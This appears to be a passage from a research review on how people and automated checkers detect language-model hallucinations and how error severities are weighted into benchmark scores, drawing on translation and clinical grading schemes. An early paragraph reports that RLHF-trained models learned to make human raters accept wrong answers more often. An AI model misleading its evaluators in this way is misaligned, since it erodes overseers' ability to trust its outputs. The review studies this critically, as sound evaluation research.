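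Zhou and colleagues also asked people, most of them non-experts recruited online, to judge whether responses were correct, incorrect or avoidant, with "unsure" as a fourth option. Participants reliably caught errors only on easy sums and on a fairly wide range of anagrams, where checking is simple. On other tasks, they did not reliably catch errors even when the questions were easy. They recognised when questions were harder, but did not reject more answers to compensate.

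Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined one possible reason people miss errors. Developers often train models on human ratings, which can reward an answer for looking right. In the study, this training did not make the models more accurate, but people given a few minutes per task accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems.

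Avoidance has since returned in some models. GPT-5-mini, for example, abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, so the loss of avoidance that Zhou and colleagues observed was not an inevitable result of progress. It is harder to tell whether people have become better at noticing the remaining errors, because newer studies use different tasks.

### What newer studies of people found

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, ran a controlled experiment on whether people detect hallucinations. Each of 27 participants, mostly students, looked at a photograph for six seconds. The photograph then disappeared, a sentence about it appeared one word at a time, and the participant decided whether the sentence matched the photograph. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had written all 120 sentences, and half contained a hallucination.

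Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They caught 91% of errors about how things in the picture related to each other, 89% of errors about which objects were there, and 86% of errors about attributes such as number or state. These differences were not statistically significant.

All three hit rates are higher than the overall accuracy, so participants must have done worse on the true sentences than on the false ones. With equal numbers of each, they must have wrongly rejected roughly 18% to 22% of the true sentences. Their hit rates therefore partly reflect a readiness to call sentences false. Most readers outside the laboratory don't expect half of what they read to be wrong, so they would probably reject fewer true statements and miss more errors.

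Zhu and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps. When someone went on to catch an error, the false word produced a stronger response than a true word, starting about a tenth of a second after it appeared. Errors that people missed did not produce this early increase. The researchers conclude that missed errors fail to trigger the brain's usual fact-checking process. If so, people who miss an error may never have considered whether it was true, and telling them to think harder about their doubts would not help. However, a lapse of attention or a forgotten detail of the picture could produce the same pattern.

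People who check text as part of their job have more at stake, but evidence on how well they notice errors is limited. *For the record*, a review of software for medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from notes made by speech recognition, which mishears words and tends to leave obvious nonsense, so a language model's errors may be harder to spot. The review also warns that omissions are difficult to notice, since the reader has to recognise that something is missing.

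*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 discharge notes drafted by a language model. The audit found one invented statement, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the statement, and the least experienced left it in. This fits the idea that whether an error is noticed depends on the reader, but a single error can't establish a detection rate.

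The audit also found six omissions. Physicians who wrote notes by hand for the same cases left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the omissions mattered little. Without that comparison, an evaluator might have marked the model down for leaving out details that doctors routinely omit.

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and similar systems. Of the 187 who used them, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Of those who said they had, 58% said the main sign was poor content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers, and another 5% relied on intuition or common sense.

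These signs help readers spot errors that look wrong, but they would not expose a false but believable birthday or court case. The survey also can't provide a detection rate, because people can report only the errors they noticed. One participant reported seeing no hallucinations but added, "I can't rule out being affected". About half of users (49%) said hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. Some said they trusted answers less when more was at stake.

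Ryser and colleagues cite an international survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. These readers can notice only errors that look wrong on sight, so laboratory hit rates overstate how many they catch.

### What automated checkers notice

Automated checkers can examine far more text than people can, but a checker without evidence also has to rely on what looks plausible. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this using 140 questions about companies' official financial filings. A model extracted the relevant figures, and a program then planted 346 errors, two or three per question. The program raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

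Four models then looked for suspicious figures without access to the filings. The next table shows the share of planted errors each caught.

| Model | Dollar amounts (270 errors) | Other large numbers (27 errors) | Percentages (49 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 37% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 56% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86% | 81% | 98% |

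The models caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar explain that many altered percentages were obviously implausible, while the altered dollar amounts were still believable for a large company. This explanation is reasonable, but their examples don't match their method. They mention percentages that moved by more than 30 points and a dollar amount that changed by 12.8%, both outside the ranges their program used.

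The two kinds of error also differed in size. Changing a profit margin from 8% to 18% more than doubles it, while no dollar amount changed by more than 40%. The percentages may have been easier to catch because they were further from the truth in relative terms. A fairer test would alter both by the same factor. Singh and Pawar also don't report how often the models flagged correct figures, and a model that flagged every percentage would have scored 100% on the percentage errors.

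### How errors become harder to find

False figures usually get used in later work. In another part of the study, four AI agents worked in sequence: one extracted figures, another made calculations from them, a third wrote a narrative, and the last reviewed it without seeing the filings. In the paper's example, a false cost of $71.2 billion leads the second agent to calculate an 8.3% increase. The third agent attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned.

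Singh and Pawar used two checkers at each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with the reference figures.

| Text checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by number matching | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72% | 92% | 98% |
| Calculations | 60% | 73% | 84% |
| Narrative | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Reviewed report | 51% | 67% | 76% |

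The table also shows why an evaluator can't simply multiply two checkers' miss rates to estimate how many errors both will miss. That calculation assumes the misses are independent. For the extracted figures, it predicts that both checkers would miss about 2% of the errors (28% × 8%), and they did. For the reviewed report, it predicts about 16%, but both missed 24%, so their misses were no longer independent.

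Singh and Pawar describe this 24% as errors that survived undetected, but some may have gone uncaught because the writer left the false figure out of the text. When they repeated the process with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checking, only 61% of the planted errors reached the final report. A study of detectability should therefore count errors that remain in the text separately from those that have dropped out.

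They also compared checking after each agent, which left 16% of the errors, with checking only at the end, which left 58%. But the check at the end could only flag errors, since no agent remained to correct them, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking early. Checking figures before anyone builds on them is still sensible. Most of the benefit came from the check on the extracted figures, which caught 75% of the errors. The checks raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions, but they had access to reference figures, and a checker without them could hardly match that rate.

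### Subtle errors, invented entries and "uncertain"

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test of 14 models with a benchmark called HaluCheck. The researchers used language models to plant errors in encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions, and classed the errors as obvious, moderate or subtle. The tested models were asked whether each text contained a hallucination, and could say they were uncertain for half credit.

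On average, the models scored 87.5% on the obvious errors, 76.7% on the moderate ones and 81.6% on the subtle ones. Oddly, they did better on subtle errors than on moderate ones, probably because a text could contain several errors and a model needed to notice only one. One subtle example, about a popular song, has five small changes and an invented citation. The score for a whole passage therefore doesn't measure how easy it is to detect a single false claim.

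The models were much worse at finding the exact words that were wrong than at judging whether a passage contained an error. This matters because a reader who knows only that a passage contains an error still has to do most of the checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on English passages, judged whether a passage contained an error with 85% accuracy, but scored 73% on locating the errors, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 71% on the first task and 43% on the second.

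HaluCheck also includes encyclopedia entries about things that don't exist, such as a kingdom with its own lunar ceremonies. We can use the published scores to work out how the models responded to these entries in English.

| Model | Published score | Called it a hallucination | Said "uncertain" | Accepted it as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 94.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 6.8% | 93.2% | 0% |

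The small Qwen model has a far better published score than Gemini, but it accepted 3% of the invented entries as true, while Gemini accepted none. Which model is better depends on whether someone looks up the entries marked "uncertain". If someone does, using Gemini prevents every error, but if people ignore that response, Gemini is almost no use as a checker.

Every entry in this part of the test was false, so a model could do well by doubting everything. Qwen3-8B seems to have done something like that. On English passages, when half were true, it was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

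Web search helped the smaller models that Qiu and colleagues tested detect errors, and it helped weaker models more than stronger ones. However, a weak model with search could still do worse than a strong model without it, because search results can be incomplete and the model has to interpret them. The benchmark has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would do better.

Planted errors give the evaluator an answer key, but they may differ from the errors models make on their own. Qiu and colleagues found that models that were good at detecting planted errors in English passages also tended to be good at detecting naturally occurring ones, with a correlation of 0.95. For records of agents at work, the correlation was only 0.17, so accuracy on planted errors was a poor predictor of accuracy on natural ones.

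The drawback of natural errors is that nobody knows in advance where they are. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, collected 400 real conversations from 2023. Three trained annotators independently judged 200 of them, and their agreement on whether a response contained a hallucination was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When annotators disagree this much, some of the hallucinations a checker appears to miss are responses whose label is disputed.

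### Confident errors and the rephrasing test

Part of that disagreement is about what a hallucination is. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for confident errors, and count an answer as confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. They chose this narrow definition because confident errors are harder to detect, since they lack an opening like "I'm not sure, but maybe" that would prompt the reader to check.

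They then divide confident errors with a rephrasing test. The evaluator asks the same question in other words, with different instructions and with different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. None of these versions may add a hint. Each question that the model originally failed to answer correctly then gets one of three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: at least one version produces the right answer. The model can retrieve the fact but did not do so when first asked.
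- *Confabulation*: no version produces the right answer, and the model never expresses uncertainty. The fact is probably missing or out of reach.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no version produces the right answer, but the model admits uncertainty at least once. Under their definition, this is not a hallucination.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. They would show that they know this if the question were worded differently.

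The test is practical, since about ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as thirty. However, it can't prove that a model lacks a fact, because an untried rewording might still produce the right answer. The error would then count as a semantic illusion instead of a confabulation, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

The distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations can help developers choose a repair. If rewording a question brings out the right answer, changing the prompt may fix the error. If no wording works, the model probably needs new information. Methods based on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations.

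Some confabulations are easy to detect. One model gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. This would be a confabulation if no rewording of the question produced the right date, but anyone who asked twice would see that something was wrong. A confabulation is much harder to catch if the model gives the same false answer every time.

### What researchers have been measuring

Kim and colleagues examined 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in their titles, published at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% counted any factual error, 21% meant output that was unfaithful to a source, and 4% meant output that contradicted itself. In total, 23% of the papers distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty.

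In a survey of 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The survey is small, and people who agree that the two differ may still disagree on where to draw the line. Few researchers had tried rewording prompts. About 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside information, but most of those had never tested whether a different prompt would remove the error.

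Kim and colleagues tested 14 existing methods for detecting hallucinations on factual questions answered by two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as answers that change when the question is repeated. The next table gives the results for these seven. In the upper half, no version of the question invited the model to admit ignorance. In the lower half, one set of versions told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

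| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No invitation to admit ignorance** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Average suspicion score (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Share that detectors missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| **With an invitation** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average suspicion score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
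| Share that detectors missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

In both halves, the detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty and missed it least often. When models were told they could decline to answer, the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, which are errors that a model keeps asserting despite having that option. Kim and colleagues conclude that methods presented as hallucination detectors mostly detect something other than hallucinations.

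This warning is useful, but results varied widely among the seven methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points in the shares missed. The confabulations in the lower half also make up only 4% of the wrong answers. The detectors received only the original question, not the rewordings or the labels. If we weight each miss rate by its share of wrong answers, the detectors missed about 35% in each half. The invitation mainly changed the labels, moving the errors that were easier to detect out of the confabulation group and leaving the hardest ones in it.

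Methods that looked for uncertain wording in the model's answer were worst at finding confabulations, which contain no such wording. Methods that read the model's internal activity did best among those based on uncertainty. Evaluators can use this to choose a detector, but a person reading the answer cannot see the model's internal activity.

### Should a hedged error count?

The argument for the narrower definition is that readers can see whether a claim is hedged. Counting hedged and confident errors together makes a cautious model look as misleading as an overconfident one.

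However, the formal rule that Kim and colleagues use doesn't always follow this principle. Suppose a model confidently gives the wrong name for a prizewinner and gets it wrong in every rewording of the question, but once says "I don't know" when invited to. The rule labels the original error as expressed uncertainty rather than a hallucination, although the user saw a confident falsehood. If a model instead says "I don't know" at first but gives the right name after a rewording, the rule counts a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, although the user saw no false statement.

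The invitation reduced the number of wrong answers counted as hallucinations from 98 to 68 in every 100, without requiring any change to the users' original answers. A developer could therefore lower the reported number of hallucinations by giving the model more ways to admit ignorance during testing, even if the model never admitted ignorance in ordinary use.

Broader definitions avoid this problem and cover more kinds of harm. A hedge protects only readers who notice it, and it can be lost when someone copies the answer into a report. Under a narrower definition, a model could also avoid all hallucinations by adding "I'm not sure" to everything it wrote, but readers couldn't tell which answers to check. In tasks such as summarising a document, users may care about unsupported claims however confidently the model states them.

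A broad definition that counts every wrong answer alike hides whether the reader was warned. It is better to label the response the reader saw as a false statement presented as fact, a hedged falsehood or an abstention, and to report all three. The rephrasing test can then help explain why an error happened, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether there was one. Evaluators can separately measure how much protection a hedge gives by showing readers the same false claim with and without it, then comparing how often they notice the error and how often they doubt true claims.

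## Grading errors by their consequences and adding the grades into one score

Two errors that readers are equally likely to miss can do very different amounts of damage. People who evaluate language models have borrowed from the scales that translators and doctors use to grade mistakes by their consequences. Most of these scales have three or four grades, and some assign a penalty to each grade so that an evaluator can add the penalties into one score.

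### Penalties for bad translations

The best-known scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which an EU-funded project developed for judging translations by people or machines. An evaluator marks each error in a text and gives it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used MQM to compare ten German translations of English news and ten English translations of Chinese news. Most came from machines and a few from people. Three professional translators marked each passage, using these penalties:

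| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark error by error | 25 |
| Major: a real error of translation or grammar | 5 |
| Minor: a small imperfection | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Neutral: a matter of taste | 0 |

A missing comma usually carries a penalty of 0.1 points, but leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma" changes the meaning and carries a penalty of 5. Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" grade above "major". Freitag and colleagues dropped it because whether an error is critical often depends on what the text is for, and the translations they graded weren't intended for any particular use.

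To choose the penalty for a major error, they tried values from 1 to 10 and repeatedly redrew their sample of passages. A penalty of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared several sets of weights in a similar way and found that penalties of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors gave the most stable ranking. Neither test measured how much damage the errors do. A score that ignored critical errors might be very stable, because rare errors vary the most from sample to sample.

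The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. In an earlier evaluation of the Chinese news, crowd workers had ranked one of the human translations last. The weights explain little of this change, since other professionals who gave each passage a single mark from 0 to 6 produced much the same ranking. Counting only major errors also made almost no difference.

The ranking depended on the weights in one close contest. On the English news, eTranslation beat Tencent's system, with 2.33 penalty points per passage against 2.35. It received slightly more penalty points for major errors and slightly fewer for minor ones, so doubling the penalty for major errors would have left the two about level. Weights can change a ranking only when one system makes more errors of one grade and fewer of another.

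The current version of MQM includes a grade for critical errors, which Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, define as errors that make the whole text unfit for its purpose or risk serious physical, financial or reputational harm. The default penalties are 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a critical error.

Other translators use quite different numbers. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics* (Prieto Ramos, 2023) deducts 1, 2, 3 or 5 points for errors in legal texts, and the worst errors can disqualify a translation. Its examples show how much the context matters. A wrong year in one of several mentions of a date loses 2 points.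 Reversing the meaning of a definition, so that it covers non-profit organisations instead of for-profit ones, loses 3. Turning "$870,941 in interest" into 870.94 million dollars loses 5 or disqualifies the translation, because someone has to repay that amount.

### Medical notes and hotel descriptions

Some medical scales grade what happened to a patient, and others grade what could have happened. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) gives examples of both. The World Health Organization's scale runs from no harm to death, while the Dean and Barber scale for medication errors scores potential harm when the outcome is unknown. People who evaluate language models nearly always have to grade potential harm, because they read the text before anyone has acted on it.

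Moramarco and colleagues asked clinicians to mark an error in a consultation note as critical if it would lead to medico-legal liability. Reiter took his example of a patient wrongly recorded as vomiting from this study, but in the original case a doctor, not a model, wrote the note, and the patient really had been vomiting. The error was calling the vomit "mainly bilious" (containing bile), which the patient never said. The study lists this error as critical, but lists as non-critical the statement that the patient's wife and children were also vomiting, when only one child had been. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that "bilious" may just have been the doctor's habitual wording, so this standard example of a critical error is debatable.

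Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger study in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4, a 2023 model, write 450 notes from consultation transcripts, in 18 experiments of 25 notes each that mostly tested different prompts and procedures. Two doctors checked each note for hallucinations (sentences the transcript did not support) and omissions (relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out), and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

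| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

In Asgari and colleagues' study, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true of a single error. But omissions were much more common, so the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations (last row, calculated from the study's totals). A hospital that looked only at hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

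*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI systems, found that omissions made up most of the severe errors. Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so always abstaining, which earns zero points on a quiz, can be the most harmful option in medicine.

The choice between two of the better prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested depends on how bad a hallucination is compared with an omission. In 25 notes, one prompt produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Counting only major errors, the first prompt is better only if a major hallucination is more than ten times as harmful as a major omission.

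Asgari and colleagues also graded the overall risk of each type of error with a grid borrowed from the certification of medical devices. One side is how likely the error is, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). The other is the harm it could do, from inconvenience to one patient up to the deaths of several. The grid is coarse, since "medium" likelihood covers everything from 10% to 60%. Testing 25 notes also can't show that an error is very unlikely, because an error that affects 10% of notes would be absent from all 25 about 7% of the time. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were testing.

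For hotel descriptions, Schmidtová and colleagues graded errors by their impact on the business. An error has low impact if customers are unlikely to complain, medium impact if they might complain without asking for compensation, and high impact if they are likely to ask for compensation or the company's reputation is at serious risk. Of 60 passages that crowd workers had marked as errors, 32 contained no error. Of the other 28, 13 contained low-impact errors, 13 medium-impact and 2 high-impact.

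These scales measure harm to different people. Liability harms the doctor or the clinic, a wrong diagnosis harms the patient, and a refund costs the travel company money. Customers complain only about errors they notice, so the hotel scale partly measures how easy an error is to notice. A false description that the traveller never discovers ranks as low impact even if it led them to choose a worse hotel.

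### From grades to a score

An evaluator can combine the grades by multiplying the rate of errors in each grade by a weight and adding the results:

weighted score = Σ<sub>g</sub> *r*<sub>g</sub> × *w*<sub>g</sub>

Here *r*<sub>g</sub> is the number of errors of grade *g* per 1,000 claims, *w*<sub>g</sub> is the weight of that grade, and a lower score is better. Suppose two models make these errors per 1,000 claims:

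| | Minor | Major | Critical | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 8 | 1 | 49 |
| Model B | 15 | 6 | 4 | 25 |

B makes about half as many errors as A, but four times as many critical ones. The next table shows both models' scores with equal weights and with weights from the translation schemes. It leaves out the 2-point grade that Prieto Ramos places between minor and major.

| Source of the weights | Minor, major, critical | Model A | Model B | Better model |
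|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | 49 | 25 | B |
| Prieto Ramos | 1, 3, 5 | 69 | 53 | B |
| *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* | 1, 5, 10 | 90 | 85 | B |
| Lommel and colleagues | 1, 5, 25 | 105 | 145 | A |
| Directorate-General for Translation | 1, 3, 30 | 94 | 153 | A |

The ranking reverses between the third row and the fourth, although only the weight of a critical error has changed. To find the weight *w* at which the models tie, keep the other weights at 1 and 5 and set the two scores equal:

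40 + (8 × 5) + *w* = 15 + (6 × 5) + 4*w*

80 + *w* = 45 + 4*w*

*w* = 35/3 ≈ 11.7

A is better than B only if a critical error is more than about 11.7 times as bad as a minor one. Choosing A means accepting 25 more minor errors and 2 more major ones to avoid 3 critical ones. The break-even weight of 11.7 is often more useful than either score, because people can decide whether a critical error should count for more or less than that without settling on an exact weight.

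Some evaluators check whether small changes to the weights would alter their ranking. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests systems that judge whether evidence supports a proposed cancer treatment. Its safety score gives a weight of 0.30 to not approving unsupported treatments, 0.20 to abstaining appropriately, 0.20 to noticing missing information, and the rest to catching particular errors. Raising or lowering each weight by 0.05, and adjusting the others to compensate, never changed the ranking. The ranking of models A and B would fail this test. If the weights of 1, 5 and 10 are rescaled to add up to 1, the critical weight is 0.625, and raising it by 0.05 would put A ahead. Passing the test is reassuring only if users' preferred weights differ by no more than roughly the amount tested, and the translation schemes above differ widely, counting a critical error from 5 to 30 times as much as a minor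 one.

A large weight on critical errors also makes a score less reliable, because those errors are rare. Suppose the figures for A and B came from a single check of 1,000 claims each, and the models are in fact equally prone to critical errors. Chance alone would still split five critical errors four to one, or more unevenly, about three times in eight. With a weight of 25, a four-to-one split would shift one model's score by 75 points more than the other's. An evaluator who cares most about critical errors therefore has to check many more claims, or deliberately test situations where such errors are likely.

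Weighted scoring also rests on the assumption that twice as many errors do twice as much damage. However, Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations who would reject a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but a seven-page sample for three or four rather than seven. Readers apparently become less tolerant as errors accumulate. They can become more tolerant when a document repeats one mistake, and Prieto Ramos generally penalises a repeated error only once.

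Adding errors into one score weights them even when no weights are assigned. *BooookScore* (2023), a measure of the quality of book summaries, deliberately assigns no severity weights, which amounts to giving every error a weight of 1. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, describe a medical test that also weights errors equally, giving 1 point for a correct answer and taking off a quarter of a point for a wrong one, however dangerous. Adding up scores on a continuous scale, such as the one from 0 to 4 in *ERRORQUAKE*, also weights errors, since one error rated 4 then counts as much as four errors rated 1.

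### Who should set the weights?

A weight is a judgement about how much damage an error does, and that damage differs from user to user. *Preliminary Stage*, part of a tutorial on MQM, states that no single scheme can suit every translation, because an error that is critical in one project may be minor in another. The project manager is supposed to base the weights on what the client and the translator agreed beforehand.

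Most people would struggle to say how many times worse a critical error is than a minor one. Lommel and colleagues suggest asking an easier question, which is how many errors of each kind would be acceptable in 1,000 words. A client who would accept 10 minor errors or 2 major ones has in effect given major errors a weight of 5. The answers also set a pass mark. In their examples, a client might allow 5 penalty points per 1,000 words in a legal translation and 28 in technical help written by users for other users.

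Part of the difference between users comes from what happens after the model responds. The undetected-error rate leaves out errors that readers catch, and a weight can do the same:

effective weight = damage if nobody notices × (1 − detection probability)

Suppose a critical error does 25 times as much damage as a minor one, and a major error 5 times as much. A user who checks nothing should choose model A. Suppose a second user has a reviewer who catches 80% of critical errors, without adding time or expense, but misses all other errors. The effective weight of a critical error falls from 25 to 5, which gives A a score of 85 and B a score of 65, so this user should choose B. B becomes the better choice once the reviewer catches more than about 53% of critical errors. Two users can therefore agree on how much damage each type of error does and still need different models. The example is simplified,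 since real reviewers also catch other errors and take time to do it.

Letting the buyer set the weights is simplest, because the buyer knows how people will use the model, but the model's errors may harm someone else. A clinic that chooses software for writing notes may worry most about being sued, while its patients, who rarely have any say in the choice, may worry most about getting the wrong treatment. A developer has a clearer conflict of interest, because with figures like those for A and B it could pick whichever published weights put its own model first. Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, as it does for measures of magnitude. So does publishing the number of errors in each grade, which lets others apply their own weights.

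### Veto rules

In a weighted score, enough minor errors always count for as much as a critical one. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, a report with 26 minor errors scores worse than a report with one critical error, such as an instruction that could kill a patient. Anyone who finds that absurd may prefer a veto, under which a single serious error fails the whole work.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 is a strict example of grading errors by their consequences. This legal test gives zero to any task with a material hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* calls a hallucination material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and minor if it is a real error but unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, found that hallucinations strongly influenced which documents lawyers preferred.

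A second veto applies to the rest of the work. Each task has a list of criteria, and a judge gives credit only if the document meets all of them. The score is the average share of the three automated judges who give a task full credit. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
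| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Medium) | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% |

Muse Spark meets a larger share of criteria than any other model in the top 15, but scores only 8.9%. Hallucinations are only part of the reason. LawNext describes a sample task, a review of contracts for a company takeover, with 57 criteria. A model with a 96% chance of meeting each one independently would meet all 57 only about 10% of the time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the best model in the original version of the test, which did not check for hallucinations, met 93.6% of the criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks.

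Models with similar combined scores can hallucinate at very different rates. In the last two rows of the table, Muse Spark scores slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra at its medium setting but makes roughly 50 times as many material hallucinations per task. A lawyer who plans to finish the draft anyway might well prefer GPT-6.2 Astra, because adding a missing point may be easier than finding a false one.

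A veto, which fails any document containing a critical error, removes the need to decide how many minor errors equal a critical one. Suppose models A and B each make 1,000 claims across 50 documents. A makes one critical error and B makes four, each in a different document. The veto would fail one of A's documents and four of B's, so A would rank higher however many minor errors it made. But if B's four critical errors were all in the same document, the models would tie, because the veto doesn't count critical errors after the first in a document.

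A veto also makes the score depend heavily on the line between "minor" and "material" errors. If a judge regrades an error from minor to material, the task loses all its credit, while under a weighted score it might lose a few points. A veto therefore works best when judges can apply the definition of a material error consistently.

Many translation schemes add up penalty points but also let a serious error fail a text outright. Prieto Ramos adds up points but allows disqualification, and Lommel and colleagues note that a single critical error automatically fails a text in many systems. Under the European Parliament's formula, one critical error can have this effect only in a short text. The formula divides the penalty points by the number of characters in the sample (or by 1,500 if the sample is shorter than that) and subtracts the result, as a percentage, from 100. If the type of error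 has a weight of 1, one critical error reduces the mark for a 1,500-character sample to zero, but takes only 10 points off the mark for a 15,000-character sample.

### One score or several

The main argument for a single score is that people have to choose between systems. A hospital can install only one system for writing notes, and a developer has to choose which version of a model to release. Someone who receives six separate measures will still weigh them against each other, probably in their head and perhaps differently each time. A formula makes the weighting explicit, so other people can criticise it. A single score also makes it harder for a developer to advertise whichever of the six measures looks best.

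The argument for separate measures is strongest when errors harm different people. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares doctors and models on decisions such as whether a patient can manage at home or needs to visit a clinic. It reports harm, where a model wrongly recommends or withholds care, separately from overburden, where a model sends patients for care they do not need. A model that sent everyone to the clinic would avoid withholding care, but it might get the same combined score as one that sometimes left sick people at home. Staff at a clinic with no free appointments need to know which of these errors a model makes.

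Readers can also use the separate figures to compare some models without weights. If one model makes fewer errors than another in every grade, it gets a better total score under any set of positive weights. Readers have to decide how much worse a critical error is only when each model does better in some grades, as A and B do.

The two approaches are compatible. *First, do NOHARM* reports both a severity-weighted score and the share of cases in which a model made a severe error. An evaluator of A and B could likewise publish each model's three error rates and weighted score, along with the break-even weight of 11.7. Readers who disagreed with the weights could then calculate new scores, which they couldn't do from the totals of 90 and 85 alone.

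## Severity distributions and the reliability of severity ratings

Publishing the number of errors in each grade also reveals grave errors that an average can hide. Suppose models C and D each make 100 errors in 1,000 claims. On a severity scale up to 4, raters give all of C's errors a 1, but give 80 of D's errors a 0.5 and the other 20 a 3. Both models have an error rate of 10% and an average severity of 1, but only D makes grave errors. Very rare grave errors barely change the average. For example, adding one error rated 4 to 1,000 errors rated 0.5 raises the average from 0.5 to about 0.503.

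An average severity rating can also fall at a level that few errors have. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of phrases that speech-recognition programs invented, used an automated judge to grade each phrase as minor, moderate or severe. Moderate errors were the rarest for every program, since most invented phrases either were harmless filler or changed the meaning. Severe errors made up just over 25% of the total for some programs and more than 38% for others.

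### A formula from earthquake science

A severity distribution contains several numbers per model, which makes it awkward to compare many models. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Jason Wang, an independent researcher, tries to summarise its upper end in a single number. Wang borrows the Gutenberg–Richter relation, which seismologists use to describe how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones:

log<sub>10</sub> *N*(*M* ≥ *m*) = *a* − *bm*

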